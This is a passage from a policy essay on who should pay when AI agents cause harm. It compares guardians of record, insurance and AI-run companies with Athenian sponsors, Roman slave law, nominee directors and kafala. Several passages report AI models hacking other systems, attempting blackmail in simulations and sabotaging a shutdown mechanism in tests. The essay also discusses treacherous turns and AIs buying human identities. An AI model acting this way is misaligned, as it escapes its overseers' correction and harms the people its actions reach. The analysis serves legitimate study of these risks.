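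Insurers also have to be able to see whether the guardian monitors her agent. If they can't, they will charge everyone the same premium, and buying monitoring software won't lower hers. The software leaves logs, so an insurer could ask for proof every month. The insurer could also refuse cover to anyone whose agent had no spending limit, which might do more good than a court's judgment two years after an accident.

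A harder problem is that thousands of guardians may use the same model. If 10,000 of them each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million accident, an insurer covering them all expects about 100 claims a year, or $100 million. Car insurers can rely on this kind of estimate because drivers mostly crash independently. But a bad update to the model could cause 500 accidents in one week, which would cost the insurer $500 million. The insurer would want to charge extra for that risk, limit what it covered or buy insurance of its own.

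An insurer that paid those claims would have a strong reason to sue the AI company, and it would have the lawyers and the data from hundreds of accidents that the trader lacks. This is one of the better arguments for combining a guardian rule with insurance, because insurance turns many victims' small claims into a large one that a developer can't ignore. The combination works only if the law stops developers from excluding their liability in contracts with deployers.

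The alternative is to make the developer pay whatever the guardian can't. That would compensate victims without requiring every shopkeeper to find an insurance policy. It reverses the AI LEAD Act's rule, under which the deployer pays when the developer can't, and puts the shortfall on the party more likely to have the money. But a poor guardian would still have no financial reason to monitor the agent. The developer would have to require monitoring as a condition of service, which it could do for agents running through its own servers but not for a model someone has downloaded.

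### Harm that nobody foresaw

Many lawyers object that no individual can foresee or control what an AI agent does. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, observes that AI systems make decisions that their developers and deployers did not program and could not entirely foresee. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point, and adds that courts in tort cases traditionally look for a clear causal link between human intent and harm. If the objection is right, making the trader pay seems unfair and may not make her agent any safer.

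The law doesn't usually require exact foresight, though. A man who leaves a bonfire burning overnight can be liable without foreseeing whose shed it will destroy. Similarly, the trader can predict that an agent with her bank details might overspend, even if she can't predict that it will try a default password. Hacking by agents is also becoming more foreseeable, since AI companies have disclosed several cases in which their models broke into other people's systems. That weakens the excuse that she couldn't have foreseen it, which might have worked in 2024.

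Strict liability depends even less on predicting the particular accident. A company that blasts rock next to a house must pay for the cracked walls even if its engineers did everything properly. It could have chosen not to blast, or to blast somewhere else. The trader likewise decides whether to run an agent and how much of her business to give it.

The comparison with explosives is weak for an agent that orders kettles, because courts reserve that rule for unusually dangerous activities. The Future of Life Institute uses the comparison for the developers of the most powerful models, where it is more convincing. A legislature could still impose strict liability on ordinary deployers, but it would need a different justification. The best one is probably that she profits from the agent, while the factory never agreed to any involvement with it.

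A better version of the objection is about who can reduce the risks. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether users, including individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise, should bear all these risks. The trader can cap her agent's spending and limit which websites it visits, but she can't retrain the model or find out why it tries to log in when it reaches a login page. The AI company can do both, or at least has a better chance of doing so.

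This suggests dividing the duties by what each party controls. The trader would answer for the access and instructions she gave, up to an insured amount, and the AI company would answer for how its model behaved within those limits. She would be mostly responsible for the shipment she couldn't afford, because she set no spending limit. The company would be mostly responsible for the stolen price list, unless she had told the agent to get it.

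Many cases will fall in between, and the factory shouldn't have to wait while the trader and the AI company argue about their shares. Joint liability would let the factory collect the full amount from either of them, and they could settle the split afterwards. That is hard on whichever is easier to sue, which is another reason for the trader to have insurance.

Unpredictability may be a bigger problem for the insurers than for the courts. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, argues that AI strains existing tort law on two points, foreseeability and causation. The 2% in the example was an assumption, and for most agents nobody has the accident records to estimate a real figure. A cautious insurer might assume 6% and charge three times as much, or refuse to insure agents that can spend money. Early premiums would then keep some useful agents off the market along with the dangerous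 ones.

A government could reduce this problem by starting with agents whose possible losses are clearly limited. If a bank will not let the trader's agent spend more than £5,000 a month, an insurer can at least work out the most it could lose through bad orders, even if it knows little about how the model works. The insurer could not do this for an agent with free access to the internet, because the damage from one stolen file or one disabled hospital system has no comparable limit.

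## An agent that owns nothing and cannot be sued

A bank can cap what the kitchenware trader's agent spends because the account is hers. If the agent misuses the money, a court can make her pay, but it has nothing to take from the agent. That is the biggest difference between an AI agent and a metic. A metic who broke a contract could lose his savings in a lawsuit, and a foreigner with no sponsor could lose his freedom. Athens could act against both directly, so it hardly mattered if sponsors did nothing.

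Set out as an argument:

1. A metic had property, freedom and the capacity to appear in court.
2. Athens could therefore punish him or make him pay, and his sponsor could be a formality.
3. An AI agent has no property, freedom or standing.
4. So any penalty for what an agent does has to fall on a human or a company.
5. So a guardian of record needs real duties, even if the Athenian sponsor had almost none.

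Metics could generally be sued and owned property, though some had little worth taking. This explains how Athens could manage without making sponsors pay, but the idea that it allowed the sponsor to be a formality is an inference, and no surviving source gives it as the reason.

Under current law, an agent has no property or standing. *Operational Agency* describes AI as "mere property", with no rights or duties and so no liability of its own. But an agent can control money that it doesn't own. Leibo and colleagues see no technical obstacle to an AI that trades shares from bank accounts it controls, without a human confirming the trades. If the account is in a human trader's name, a court can order the bank to freeze it. If the money is in a cryptocurrency wallet and only the agent has the key, the court has nobody to give that order to.

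Some penalties can fall on the agent itself. A regulator can revoke its credential, or a hosting company can shut it down, without first finding a guilty human. But these measures only stop the agent. Deleting the software that took the factory's price list gets the factory no money, so compensation still has to come from a person or a company.

That person does not have to be the guardian, since an AI company or an insurer could pay instead. Still, the argument is a good reason not to copy the sponsor's light duties. Athens could keep those duties light because a creditor could sue the metic.

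### The slave as a closer parallel

Athens made slave owners answer for what their slaves had done. Hypereides wrote a speech for a man who had wanted to buy a slave boy but ended up buying the boy's father and brother too, along with the perfume shop that the father, Midas, managed. He paid 4,000 drachmas, and the contract made him responsible for the shop's debts, which turned out to be about 30,000 drachmas.

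Hypereides argued that Athenogenes, who had sold the slave Midas, should pay the debts Midas had run up. He cited a law of Solon that made an owner settle the losses and offences of a slave who was working for him at the time. Athenogenes was himself a metic, from Egypt, and the buyer sued him, not his sponsor. If anyone in Athens resembled a guardian of record with liability, it was Midas's owner.

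Roman law is more useful here because Roman jurists wrote down the details. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Roman law recognised a slave as a being with a will but gave him no formal duties, which caused strain as slaves did more business. A merchant who sold wine on credit to a slave could not sue him for the price, just as a supplier can't sue the trader's AI agent.

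Roman law solved this by letting the merchant sue the owner. How much the owner owed depended on how the slave had come to make the deal. If the owner had ordered it, *Operational Agency* explains, he owed the whole debt. If the slave was trading with a *peculium*, a fund the slave managed, the owner owed no more than the fund was worth. Under other rules, an owner who put a slave in charge of a shop owed all the debts the slave ran up in managing it, and an owner who had profited from a deal owed at least what he had gained.

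The trader looks more like a Roman owner who put a slave in charge of a shop. She appointed the agent to do her buying and gave it access to her business account, so a Roman supplier could have sued her for the full price of the shipment. Writers on AI tend to pick the *peculium* as the comparison, but it better fits someone who gives an agent a separate sum and lets it trade with that money.

These rules covered contracts. If a slave stole something or damaged a neighbour's property, the owner could either pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim, which lawyers call noxal surrender. The jurist Gaius wrote in the second century AD that it would be unfair for a slave's wrongdoing to cost the owner more than the slave himself. An owner who had known about the wrong and could have prevented it lost this option and had to pay in full.

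Noxal surrender would do little for the factory. The trader could hand over a copy of her agent and keep using the original, and the factory could probably subscribe to similar software. A surrendered slave, however, was worth something to the victim, and his old owner no longer had him.

Roman liability also followed the wrongdoer. If the owner sold the slave before the victim sued, the buyer had to pay or surrender the slave. This rule would be risky for AI agents. If the trader's agent caused the factory a huge loss, the trader could sell the agent to a company with no assets, leaving the factory with a worthless claim. If a Roman owner freed the slave, the victim sued the freedman himself. That supports the argument about metics, since victims didn't have to go through an owner once they could sue a free man.

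### A $200,000 fund and $1 million of harm

Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium" for AI agents. The law could require an agent to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might cause, much as buyers and sellers put money in escrow.

Suppose a freight broker gives an AI agent $200,000 to buy and resell cargo space. The law limits her liability to that fund, so her other $300,000 is protected. The agent reroutes a refrigerated container to save fuel, and as a result a drug company that has never dealt with the broker loses $1 million of vaccine. The drug company collects $200,000 and bears the other $800,000. If five companies had owned the vaccine in equal shares, each would have lost $200,000 and collected $40,000.

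The table compares this limit with some alternatives, assuming that the broker is liable for the accident and can't protect any of her assets through bankruptcy.

| Rule | Fund pays | Broker pays | Insurer pays | Drug company bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability stops at the fund | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $800,000 |
| Broker liable without limit | $200,000 | $300,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Fund plus $500,000 of insurance | $200,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
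| Fund plus $800,000 of insurance | $200,000 | $0 | $800,000 | $0 |

Unlimited liability ruins the broker and still leaves the drug company with half the loss. Insurance works better, though here too the law would have to require enough coverage.

A modern law should also change the order of payment so that the owner is paid last. A Roman owner could usually deduct what the slave owed him before creditors received anything from the *peculium*. If the broker had lent $50,000 of the fund and could take it back first, the drug company would get only $150,000.

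Limiting liability to a fund is much easier to defend for contracts than for accidents. A shipping line that sells space to the agent can check the fund's size and ask for payment in advance if it seems too small, but the drug company had no chance to do either. The Romans generally used the *peculium* for contracts and dealt with wrongs separately, and modern legislators should keep that distinction.

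A moral objection to the whole comparison is that Roman slaves were people and these rules helped their owners profit from them. Simon Chesterman, the law professor who wrote *From Slaves to Synths?*, accepts that the *peculium* resembled an early limited company, but says that relying on the law of slavery is "not the strongest case to be made" for creating something similar today. The broker's fund in the example would work just as well if it were called a deposit.

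### Seizing the agent

A fund helps only if somebody has paid into it beforehand. Maritime law has a way to get money when nobody has and the owner is out of reach. In an action *in rem* ("against a thing"), the authorities arrest a ship and the claimant sues the ship itself. If the owners don't come to court and satisfy the claim, the court can have the ship or its cargo sold. Leibo and colleagues point out that this practice arose because ships can do enormous damage while their owners are far away or hidden behind shell companies, and that it never depended on anyone believing ships were conscious.

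They suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI agent's operating capital or "arrest" its core software.

Seizing an agent is a good way to bring a reluctant owner to court, but a poor way to pay victims when no owner appears. The kitchenware trader would come to court quickly if she lost the use of her agent. Similarly, shipowners usually put up security to get a seized ship back, because it loses money every day it sits idle. But a ship may be worth millions and has to enter a port sooner or later. An agent that runs a scam from a rented server with $40 of credit leaves the victims $40, and its owner can start another copy elsewhere.

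Leibo and colleagues considered requiring every AI to have a human or a corporation behind it, which they call the "sponsor" solution, and judged it insufficient. They argued that an owner may escape liability by claiming he neither controlled nor foresaw the agent's decision, and that some agents will have no owner anyone can find. A statute could remove the first defense by making owners liable even for decisions they didn't control or foresee. The ownerless agents are a good reason to allow seizure as well, but not to give up on naming a human for all the others.

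### Why penalties for humans may not be enough

Arbel and colleagues want the law to give the AI itself a reason to behave, as well as provide compensation. They use the case of the murderous Walmart employee to show why penalties for humans won't give the AI that reason.

They accept that holding Walmart liable is often useful. A manager may have ordered the killings, company policy may have encouraged them, or Walmart could easily have prevented them by choosing or supervising its staff better. But an employee who kills usually does so for his own reasons, and Walmart can't afford to watch every employee all day. The killer already knows his own plans, so the best chance of stopping him would be lost if the law could never punish him.

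The comparison works only if AI agents also pursue goals that their owners don't fully know. Arbel and colleagues think they do, because of the way companies train them. A developer rewards a model for good answers and penalises it for bad ones, but the model doesn't always generalise from these examples as the developer hoped. Similarly, a puppy told off for urinating in the living room may conclude that the bedroom is fine. The developer then trains the model to persist with long tasks, which seems to make it both more inclined to pursue goals and better at reaching them.

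The trader's instruction to keep the shop stocked is added to all this, so she can't know exactly what her agent will try to do. She could check every decision, but then she would have little reason to use an agent. Arbel and colleagues also give examples of unwanted goals. One version of ChatGPT learned to please its users to the point of encouraging dangerous ideas, and some leading models attempted blackmail in simulations.

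The Walmart comparison is slightly unfair, however, because an AI company creates its model and can retrain it, which Walmart can't do with an employee. Developer liability therefore falls on someone with far more influence over the agent than an employer has over an employee who kills someone. The argument is strongest for harms that occur even though the developer tested the model properly and the trader supervised it sensibly. Strict liability might not prevent many of those harms, but it could still compensate the victims.

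### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its owners would have to disclose who they are and would normally risk only the money they had invested.

The trader would set up an A-corp and give a managing AI a secret digital key. Anything an AI did with the key would legally be the company's act. The managing AI could give other AIs more limited permissions, such as reading network settings but not changing them, or making purchases of up to $100. If the managing AI gave broad powers to another AI that misused them, the A-corp would still be liable.

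This arrangement is supposed to give the managing AI something to lose. Almost any goal takes money and computing power, and an A-corp that harms someone has to pay damages, which leaves less of both. A competent manager will therefore take precautions and be careful about whom it trusts. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. If the first controls the A-corp, it might let the second look up taxis to the airport but not buy the tickets.

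They expect A-corps whose managers get this wrong to run out of money and close. The survivors would be companies whose AIs work towards the same goals and respond sensibly to the threat of damages. But competition also rewards companies that break the law without getting caught, so an A-corp that secretly cheats its customers may well outlast an honest one.

A more serious difficulty appears in one of their footnotes. The A-corp's human owner can take its money out as dividends and close it down. If the AI has goals of its own, a fine therefore costs it only what the owner would have let it spend on them. Arbel and colleagues reply that an owner might let a successful AI use some of the profits as a kind of salary. That may happen, but it is a weak basis for deterrence. The agent that most needs deterring is the one with different aims, and it has less reason to mind losing the shop's money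 than an agent that cares only about stocking the trader's shop.

An A-corp with little money would be as judgment-proof as a poor guardian, and its manager would have as little reason to take care.

### Whether penalties would deter an AI

People obey the law partly because they fear prison or would be ashamed to be caught. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law can also influence an AI agent, which may have no such feelings, because an agent that pursues goals will adjust to whatever makes them harder to reach. If a program runs too slowly on old hardware, the agent moves the work to the cloud, and it would take a likely fine into account in the same way. Their online simulation lets readers change the legal payoffs and see how real models respond. This is useful evidence, though real lawsuits are slower and much less certain than payoffs in a simulation.

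AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* makes a similar argument from corporations, which respond to fines without being conscious. The comparison is weaker than it looks because corporations respond through the people in them, as managers worry about their jobs and shareholders about their money. In an A-corp, the AIs would have to respond for themselves or wait for the owner to intervene.

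A fine can deter an AI only if the AI knows about it, thinks it likely, and will still have a use for the money when the fine arrives. The trader's freight-comparing sub-agents finish by evening, so a judgment two years later takes nothing from them. A fine is more likely to deter her purchasing agent, which runs for months and has a budget to protect.

Some evidence suggests that models react to the prospect of being shut down. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again if shut down, the models that already resisted shutdown did so more often. These models responded when they had more to lose, but they did so by trying to disable the penalty. A burglar who fears prison may likewise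 give up burglary or get better at avoiding the police.

A penalty also has to reach the right AI. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is always blamed for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't stop Betty. If instead both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to everything so that Betty can carry on, and the law has to punish both. Copies of an AI model might resemble either pair of twins, and a court would have trouble telling which.

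### Hiding behind the agent

The most practical objection to AI personhood is that humans would use it to avoid paying damages. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car. *From Slaves to Synths?*, which cites Bryson, Diamantis and Grant on this point, calls such a lawsuit "an empty formality" if the car owns nothing.

Something similar happened to the creditors of the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to stabilise the price of tin. The council was a separate legal person and borrowed heavily to buy tin. In 1985 it ran out of money, and the creditors sued the member governments. Britain's highest court decided in 1989 that the council alone owed the debts. The governments later paid part of the money in a settlement, but no court had ordered them to.

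Arbel and colleagues reply that the owners of an A-corp would at least lose their investment, and that a human who ordered the harm would remain personally liable. A court can also make the owners pay the company's debts, known as "piercing the corporate veil", if they gave it too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. Arbel and colleagues want courts to do this readily in cases involving AI.

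It is hard to predict when a court will do so. In Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, the former federal judge Katherine Forrest says the decision would depend partly on whether the owners had followed corporate formalities and whether the AI was doing what they expected. An owner could argue that almost any harmful act by an AI was unexpected. A victim might therefore spend years in court before learning whether there was any money to collect.

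Chesterman would rather have strict duties of oversight and require financial security from the start, which seems better for victims. Legislators could combine this approach with A-corps by refusing to register any without enough capital or insurance. Arbel and colleagues are open to changing the liability rules, and say that A-corps could even have unlimited liability if experience showed the need, which would in effect make the owner a guardian of record.

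### Rights and the off-switch

Some proposals would give AIs rights of their own. Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a legislature can separate, so an AI might be able to make contracts and face penalties without being able to vote. They also report Salib and Goldstein's argument that AIs should have property and contract rights to protect humans. The threat of taking an AI's property can't deter it if it owns nothing.

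*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes going further and giving an AI ownership of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and of the computing power it needs to exist. Nobody could take these away, just as nobody may take away a person's right to bodily integrity. This is meant to give a very powerful AI a reason to keep an agreement with humans. But it conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's argument, because a court can't threaten an AI with the loss of property that can never be seized.

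Giving AIs rights might also make it illegal to switch off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict and that courts know how to balance them. That answer works when there is time for a hearing. If an agent is breaking into a hospital's computers, the law would have to let people shut it down first and hold the hearing afterwards, much as police can arrest a suspect before trial.

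The harder problem is that property gives an AI power. It might behave well for years, then turn on people once it was rich enough, which AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn. Arbel and colleagues reply that a badly motivated AI would try to gather resources anyway, and that with A-corps it would do so where a court could see and confiscate them. It would also have less to gain from breaking the law if it could prosper by keeping it. Other A-corps would have reason to defend a stable legal order because they would profit from it.

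These replies are partly convincing, but an AI waiting for its chance would presumably obey every court order in the meantime, so regulators would learn very little from its clean record. The reply about other A-corps also assumes that enough of them would side with the courts, which nobody can guarantee.

Even well-behaved A-corps might come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that the profits of automation will go to somebody even without A-corps, perhaps to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and distribute the money. People could also vote to keep AIs out of critical industries or to let an A-corp grow only as it earned trust. But rich companies already lobby against taxes and rules they dislike, and A-corps could do the same.

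A limit on what an A-corp may own would reduce this danger, and a purchasing agent for a kitchenware shop does not need millions. But an A-corp with less money has less to lose, so any limit would also weaken deterrence.

### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have already decided against AI personhood. Idaho banned it in 2022, in a law that also denies personhood to animals, the environment and inanimate objects. Liebman (2026) reports in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that the bill's sponsor warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Utah passed a similar law in 2024. Liebman objects that corporations, ships and towns are already legal persons, and that on the leading theory a legal person is anything with legal rights or duties.

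The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have passed or introduced laws denying that AI can have consciousness, personhood or moral status. Oklahoma's House approved its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The count includes North Dakota, but Liebman found that legislators there removed the ban before passing the bill. The article also objects that these laws settle the question permanently, which is an exaggeration because legislatures can repeal them.

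A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives would void any attempt to shift blame solely onto an AI system, and owners who failed to supervise an AI could be found negligent. This would protect victims better than a ban on AI personhood alone, which doesn't settle who should pay instead.

It isn't clear whether Idaho's ban would stop an A-corp, because the legal person would be a company with human owners, and Idaho still recognises companies. Wyoming and Tennessee already allow some organisations to govern themselves through software. But Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey, who thinks the ban conflicts with the legal status of AI-operated companies and should be repealed.

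The simpler measures don't raise this problem. Idaho could require the freight broker to post a bond or buy insurance without recognising her agent as a person. It could probably also let courts seize the agent's account. American courts already hear forfeiture cases in which the defendant is a car or a sum of cash, and neither becomes a person as a result.

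## Sponsors in name only

Suppose the kitchenware trader doesn't want to be her agent's guardian of record, so she pays a neighbour £50 to put his name in the register instead. He is a real person with a valid passport, so the entry looks normal. But he is only a nominee, someone who lends his name but has no control. He has no access to the agent, doesn't know what it buys, and couldn't pay the factory.

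A guardian with some control can fail too. She may be a scapegoat who takes the blame for an agent that other people designed badly, or she may be overloaded, with authority over far more agents than she can watch. Nominees are the easiest to study because people have hired them to front companies for decades.

### Names for hire

John Mawson, a retired supermarket worker, lived near Consett, an old steel town in north-east England. He and his wife were directors of fifteen companies between them. He had no idea what the companies did until he looked online and found that one owned hardcore porn sites that billed customers $40 a month after a three-day free trial. "All we're supposed to be is just the names," he told reporters. According to the Taipei Times (2016), more than 400 people in and around Consett had served as directors of more than 1,000 businesses. Some of the businesses broke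 the law, but nobody had charged the directors or the agent who supplied them.

The agent charged his clients a few thousand pounds for a company with a British address and director. Tax Research UK's *The scandal of UK company regulation* (2016) quotes a rate for directors of £50 in cash, plus £150 a year for forwarding the company's post. Global Dating Insights repeats Mawson's remark: "We were all on the dole and it was free money."

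A rule that requires a local name can create this kind of market. HMRC, the British tax authority, tried to stop a fraud involving thousands of tiny companies by letting only companies with UK directors claim certain tax incentives. Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals use “muppets” to commit corporate fraud* (2025) describes how the fraudsters got round this by hiring British people. One of them, Donna, advertised the scheme to her friends on Facebook, offering £450 a time, up to four times each. She was a director of 23 companies, typically for a few months each before someone living in the Philippines replaced her. A register of AI agents that allowed easy transfers would have the same weakness, because a respectable local guardian could register an agent and then hand it over to somebody no court could reach.

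### Asking for a passport

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman ran two large field experiments on how easy it is to buy a company that nobody can trace. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the results. In 2010–11, the researchers posed as consultants and emailed almost 3,800 firms that set up companies for customers. They asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm required. They randomly varied the customer's nationality and other signs of risk, and approached each firm twice, at least three months apart. They repeated the experiment in 2020–21 with about 5,400 approaches.

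| Firm's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Wanted authenticated photo ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Wanted photo ID, not authenticated | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Wanted no ID | 8.7% | 10% |

A customer who wanted an untraceable company would have had to send about eleven emails in the first round and ten in the second. In the first round, he would have needed more than 25 in offshore financial centres but only about ten in the rich countries of the OECD. American firms rarely answered, but 274 of the 660 that did were willing to set up a company without any identification. The firms also took little notice of whether a customer looked risky.

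The slight worsening over the decade may not reflect a real change, because the two rounds used different pools of firms. But governments tightened their rules between the rounds, and Findley and colleagues found no sign that this helped. Many countries had set up public registers of companies' real owners but didn't require proof, and the British register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

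The experiment also understates the problem, because it tests whether a firm asks for a passport. Donna has one, so a firm could pass the test and still sell companies to people who hide behind her.

Britain has required directors to prove their identity since 18 November 2025. A year later, Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reported that around 90% of live companies had complied. Reaching that level took many warning letters, 983,000 in about six months according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026), which puts the maximum fine at £2,000. Young's *Three directors fined in first identity verification prosecutions* (2026) reports that the first prosecutions came only in September 2026, when a court fined three directors.

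These checks should eliminate invented directors like Mr Christ. They may well increase demand for nominees like Donna, as Tax Policy Associates predicted before the checks began, because a fraudster who can no longer invent a director has to hire one. The official figures can't show whether this has happened, since they count a nominee who shows her own passport as a verified director.

The United States, by contrast, has moved to cut back the register of company owners it launched under a 2021 law. ICIJ's *FinCEN plans to delete data on U.S. companies from beneficial ownership database* (2025) reports that officials planned to delete the data on American companies and require reports only from foreign businesses with foreign owners. A new government could cut back a register of AI guardians in the same way.

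### Selling a name to an AI

Leibo and colleagues worry that poor people may routinely sell their credentials, perhaps including biometric data, to wealthy AIs. An agent that earns its own money but has no owner would have an obvious reason to buy the use of a human name. For now, the more likely buyer is a human operator who wants to stay out of court, but the seller is in much the same position either way.

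The seller's neighbours could suffer as well. Leibo and colleagues suggest that people might come to trust all poor people's credentials less, assuming that poor people are more likely to sell them. If an honest cleaner used an agent to find work, customers' systems might then reject the agent because of her postcode.

Their remedy is to make digital identities non-transferable. This would help against someone who buys a stolen key, but Donna filled in the forms herself and never transferred her identity to anyone. A nominee guardian could likewise scan his own face every ninety days and collect his £50 without supervising the agent.

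A sponsor in name only could also end up with a debt he did not expect. InDaily Queensland's *Revealed* (2020) describes a scheme that used homeless Australians as "dummy" directors. Investigators traced dozens of these directors to almost 200 companies, many of which went into liquidation owing tens of millions of dollars. One woman, Ms Baker, became director of a second company without her knowledge and spent years trying to escape the consequences.

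Tax Policy Associates wants widely publicised prosecutions of people like Donna. It also wants Companies House to warn new directors about the penalties for fronting a company, and to make them type a statement that they understand the warning. The warning is a good idea. Prosecutions would probably deter some people, but they'd fall on the poorest and least informed person in the scheme, and the operator could hire somebody else the same week. One reader of the proposal replied that someone they knew with a learning disability seemed to be a victim of this kind of recruitment. It would be better to prosecute the recruiters first.

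### Taking the blame for someone else's design

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite typically having had only limited control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

In March 2018, for example, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Federal investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber also kept the manufacturer's emergency braking switched off whenever its own computer was driving.

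Vasquez had been looking at her phone, which the investigators named as the probable cause. But they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about complacency, the well-known tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging the company with a crime. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

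A nominee can still become a scapegoat. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe Lu Zhang, a New Zealand woman who fronted companies for a firm called GT Group. A court convicted her on 74 counts of giving a false address, then quickly released her once it was clear that she knew of no other crimes. GT Group had set up companies that others used to launder money for a Mexican drug cartel, but the rest of what it did was legal in New Zealand.

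A guardian rule could put the trader in the same position. Suppose her AI company's software asks her to approve "supplier research" and she clicks yes, with no warning that the research might include trying passwords. After the theft, the company can produce a record of her approval with her name and the time. A court should ask what the screen showed her and what she could have done about it. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. That test is sensible, but the company will know far more than she does about what was possible.

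### More agents than one person can watch

Even a guardian with proper controls and good information may not use them well. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists got about 80% of cases right when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to about 46%.

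Training doesn't seem to solve this. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. All had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 73% on average, against 85% for the rest.

Neither experiment involved AI agents, and a doctor knows much more about reading scans than the trader knows about computer security. The participants also had only a modest number of cases, while a guardian of record might have thousands.

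Suppose a delivery company names one employee as guardian of 50 agents, and each agent refers 40 doubtful decisions a day to her. At 30 seconds per decision, she would need almost 17 hours a day. If she has only two hours, she can spend 3.6 seconds on each decision, which is enough time to click "approve" but not to review it. The workload may soon grow. Arbel and colleagues quote the developer of Kimi K2.5 as saying that the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents by itself.

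### Named managers in British finance

Britain's Senior Managers Regime is probably the best existing test of naming individuals inside firms. It began in 2016, after the financial crisis left many people angry that banks had failed and hardly anyone in charge had been penalised. Firms must seek a regulator's approval for their most senior managers and set out in writing what each one is responsible for. The regulator can penalise a manager if the firm breaks a rule in his area and he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

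Penalties have been rare. By autumn 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had opened 34 investigations involving senior managers and fined one person, according to its figures. Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* later reported 64 investigations and still only one enforcement action. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2024) found that the FCA had closed 32 such cases since the start of 2022 and taken action in two.

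Low numbers don't prove the regime has failed. It covered only banks and similar lenders at first, and reached about 48,000 other firms in December 2019, so the early figures leave out most of the industry. A manager who knows her name is on a document may also behave better, leaving nothing to investigate. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), from the authority that supervises banks and insurers, says the regime is widely regarded as having improved firms' safety and soundness. But the PRA helps run the regime, and "widely regarded" describes opinion. Nobody can compare these banks with identical banks whose managers had no named responsibilities.

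Firms must certify every year that certain staff below senior level are fit for their jobs, which for some large firms means thousands of assessments. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that several firms said the certificate had become a formality. The government now intends to remove the requirement from legislation, and both it and the regulators want to halve the regime's burden while keeping senior managers accountable. Some respondents warned that cutting too many senior roles might leave the remaining managers with too much to answer for.

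Under the British regime, a bank's head of risk has a staff, a budget and the authority to stop things, and the bank still owes its own fines and debts. A guardian rule for shopkeepers would lack these advantages. Large companies that deploy thousands of agents could copy the regime fairly easily by naming one executive for a class of agents. Naming a junior employee for each agent would look stricter but would mostly produce paperwork rather than oversight.

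### When the sponsor holds the power

A sponsor who does nothing is bad for the people an agent harms, but giving sponsors too much power can hurt those they sponsor, as migrant workers in the Gulf have found.

Under the Gulf's *kafala* system, a migrant's right to live in the country depends on a sponsor, usually the employer. A sponsor could cancel a worker's residence permit or report him for "absconding", and the police could then arrest and deport the worker. In several countries the worker needed the sponsor's consent to change jobs, and in Qatar and Saudi Arabia he often needed it to go home. Human rights organisations have documented many employers who withheld wages or took workers' passports. A worker who complained risked losing both his job and his right to stay in the country.

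Qatar and Saudi Arabia have loosened these rules since 2018, though some groups, especially domestic workers in Saudi Arabia, benefited less. Some citizens act as kafala sponsors in name only, selling "free visas" and letting the migrant find work elsewhere. This is generally illegal, so the sponsor can demand more money at each renewal and the migrant has nobody to complain to. The nominal sponsor has power over the migrant because the migrant is the one who gets deported, whereas in Consett the hidden operator had power over the nominee.

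Athens had some of the same conditions, since a foreigner without a sponsor could lose his freedom. A metic's sponsor might therefore have threatened to withdraw, although no surviving source describes one doing so. A freed slave who had to keep his former owner as sponsor was worse off, because he couldn't choose a kinder one.

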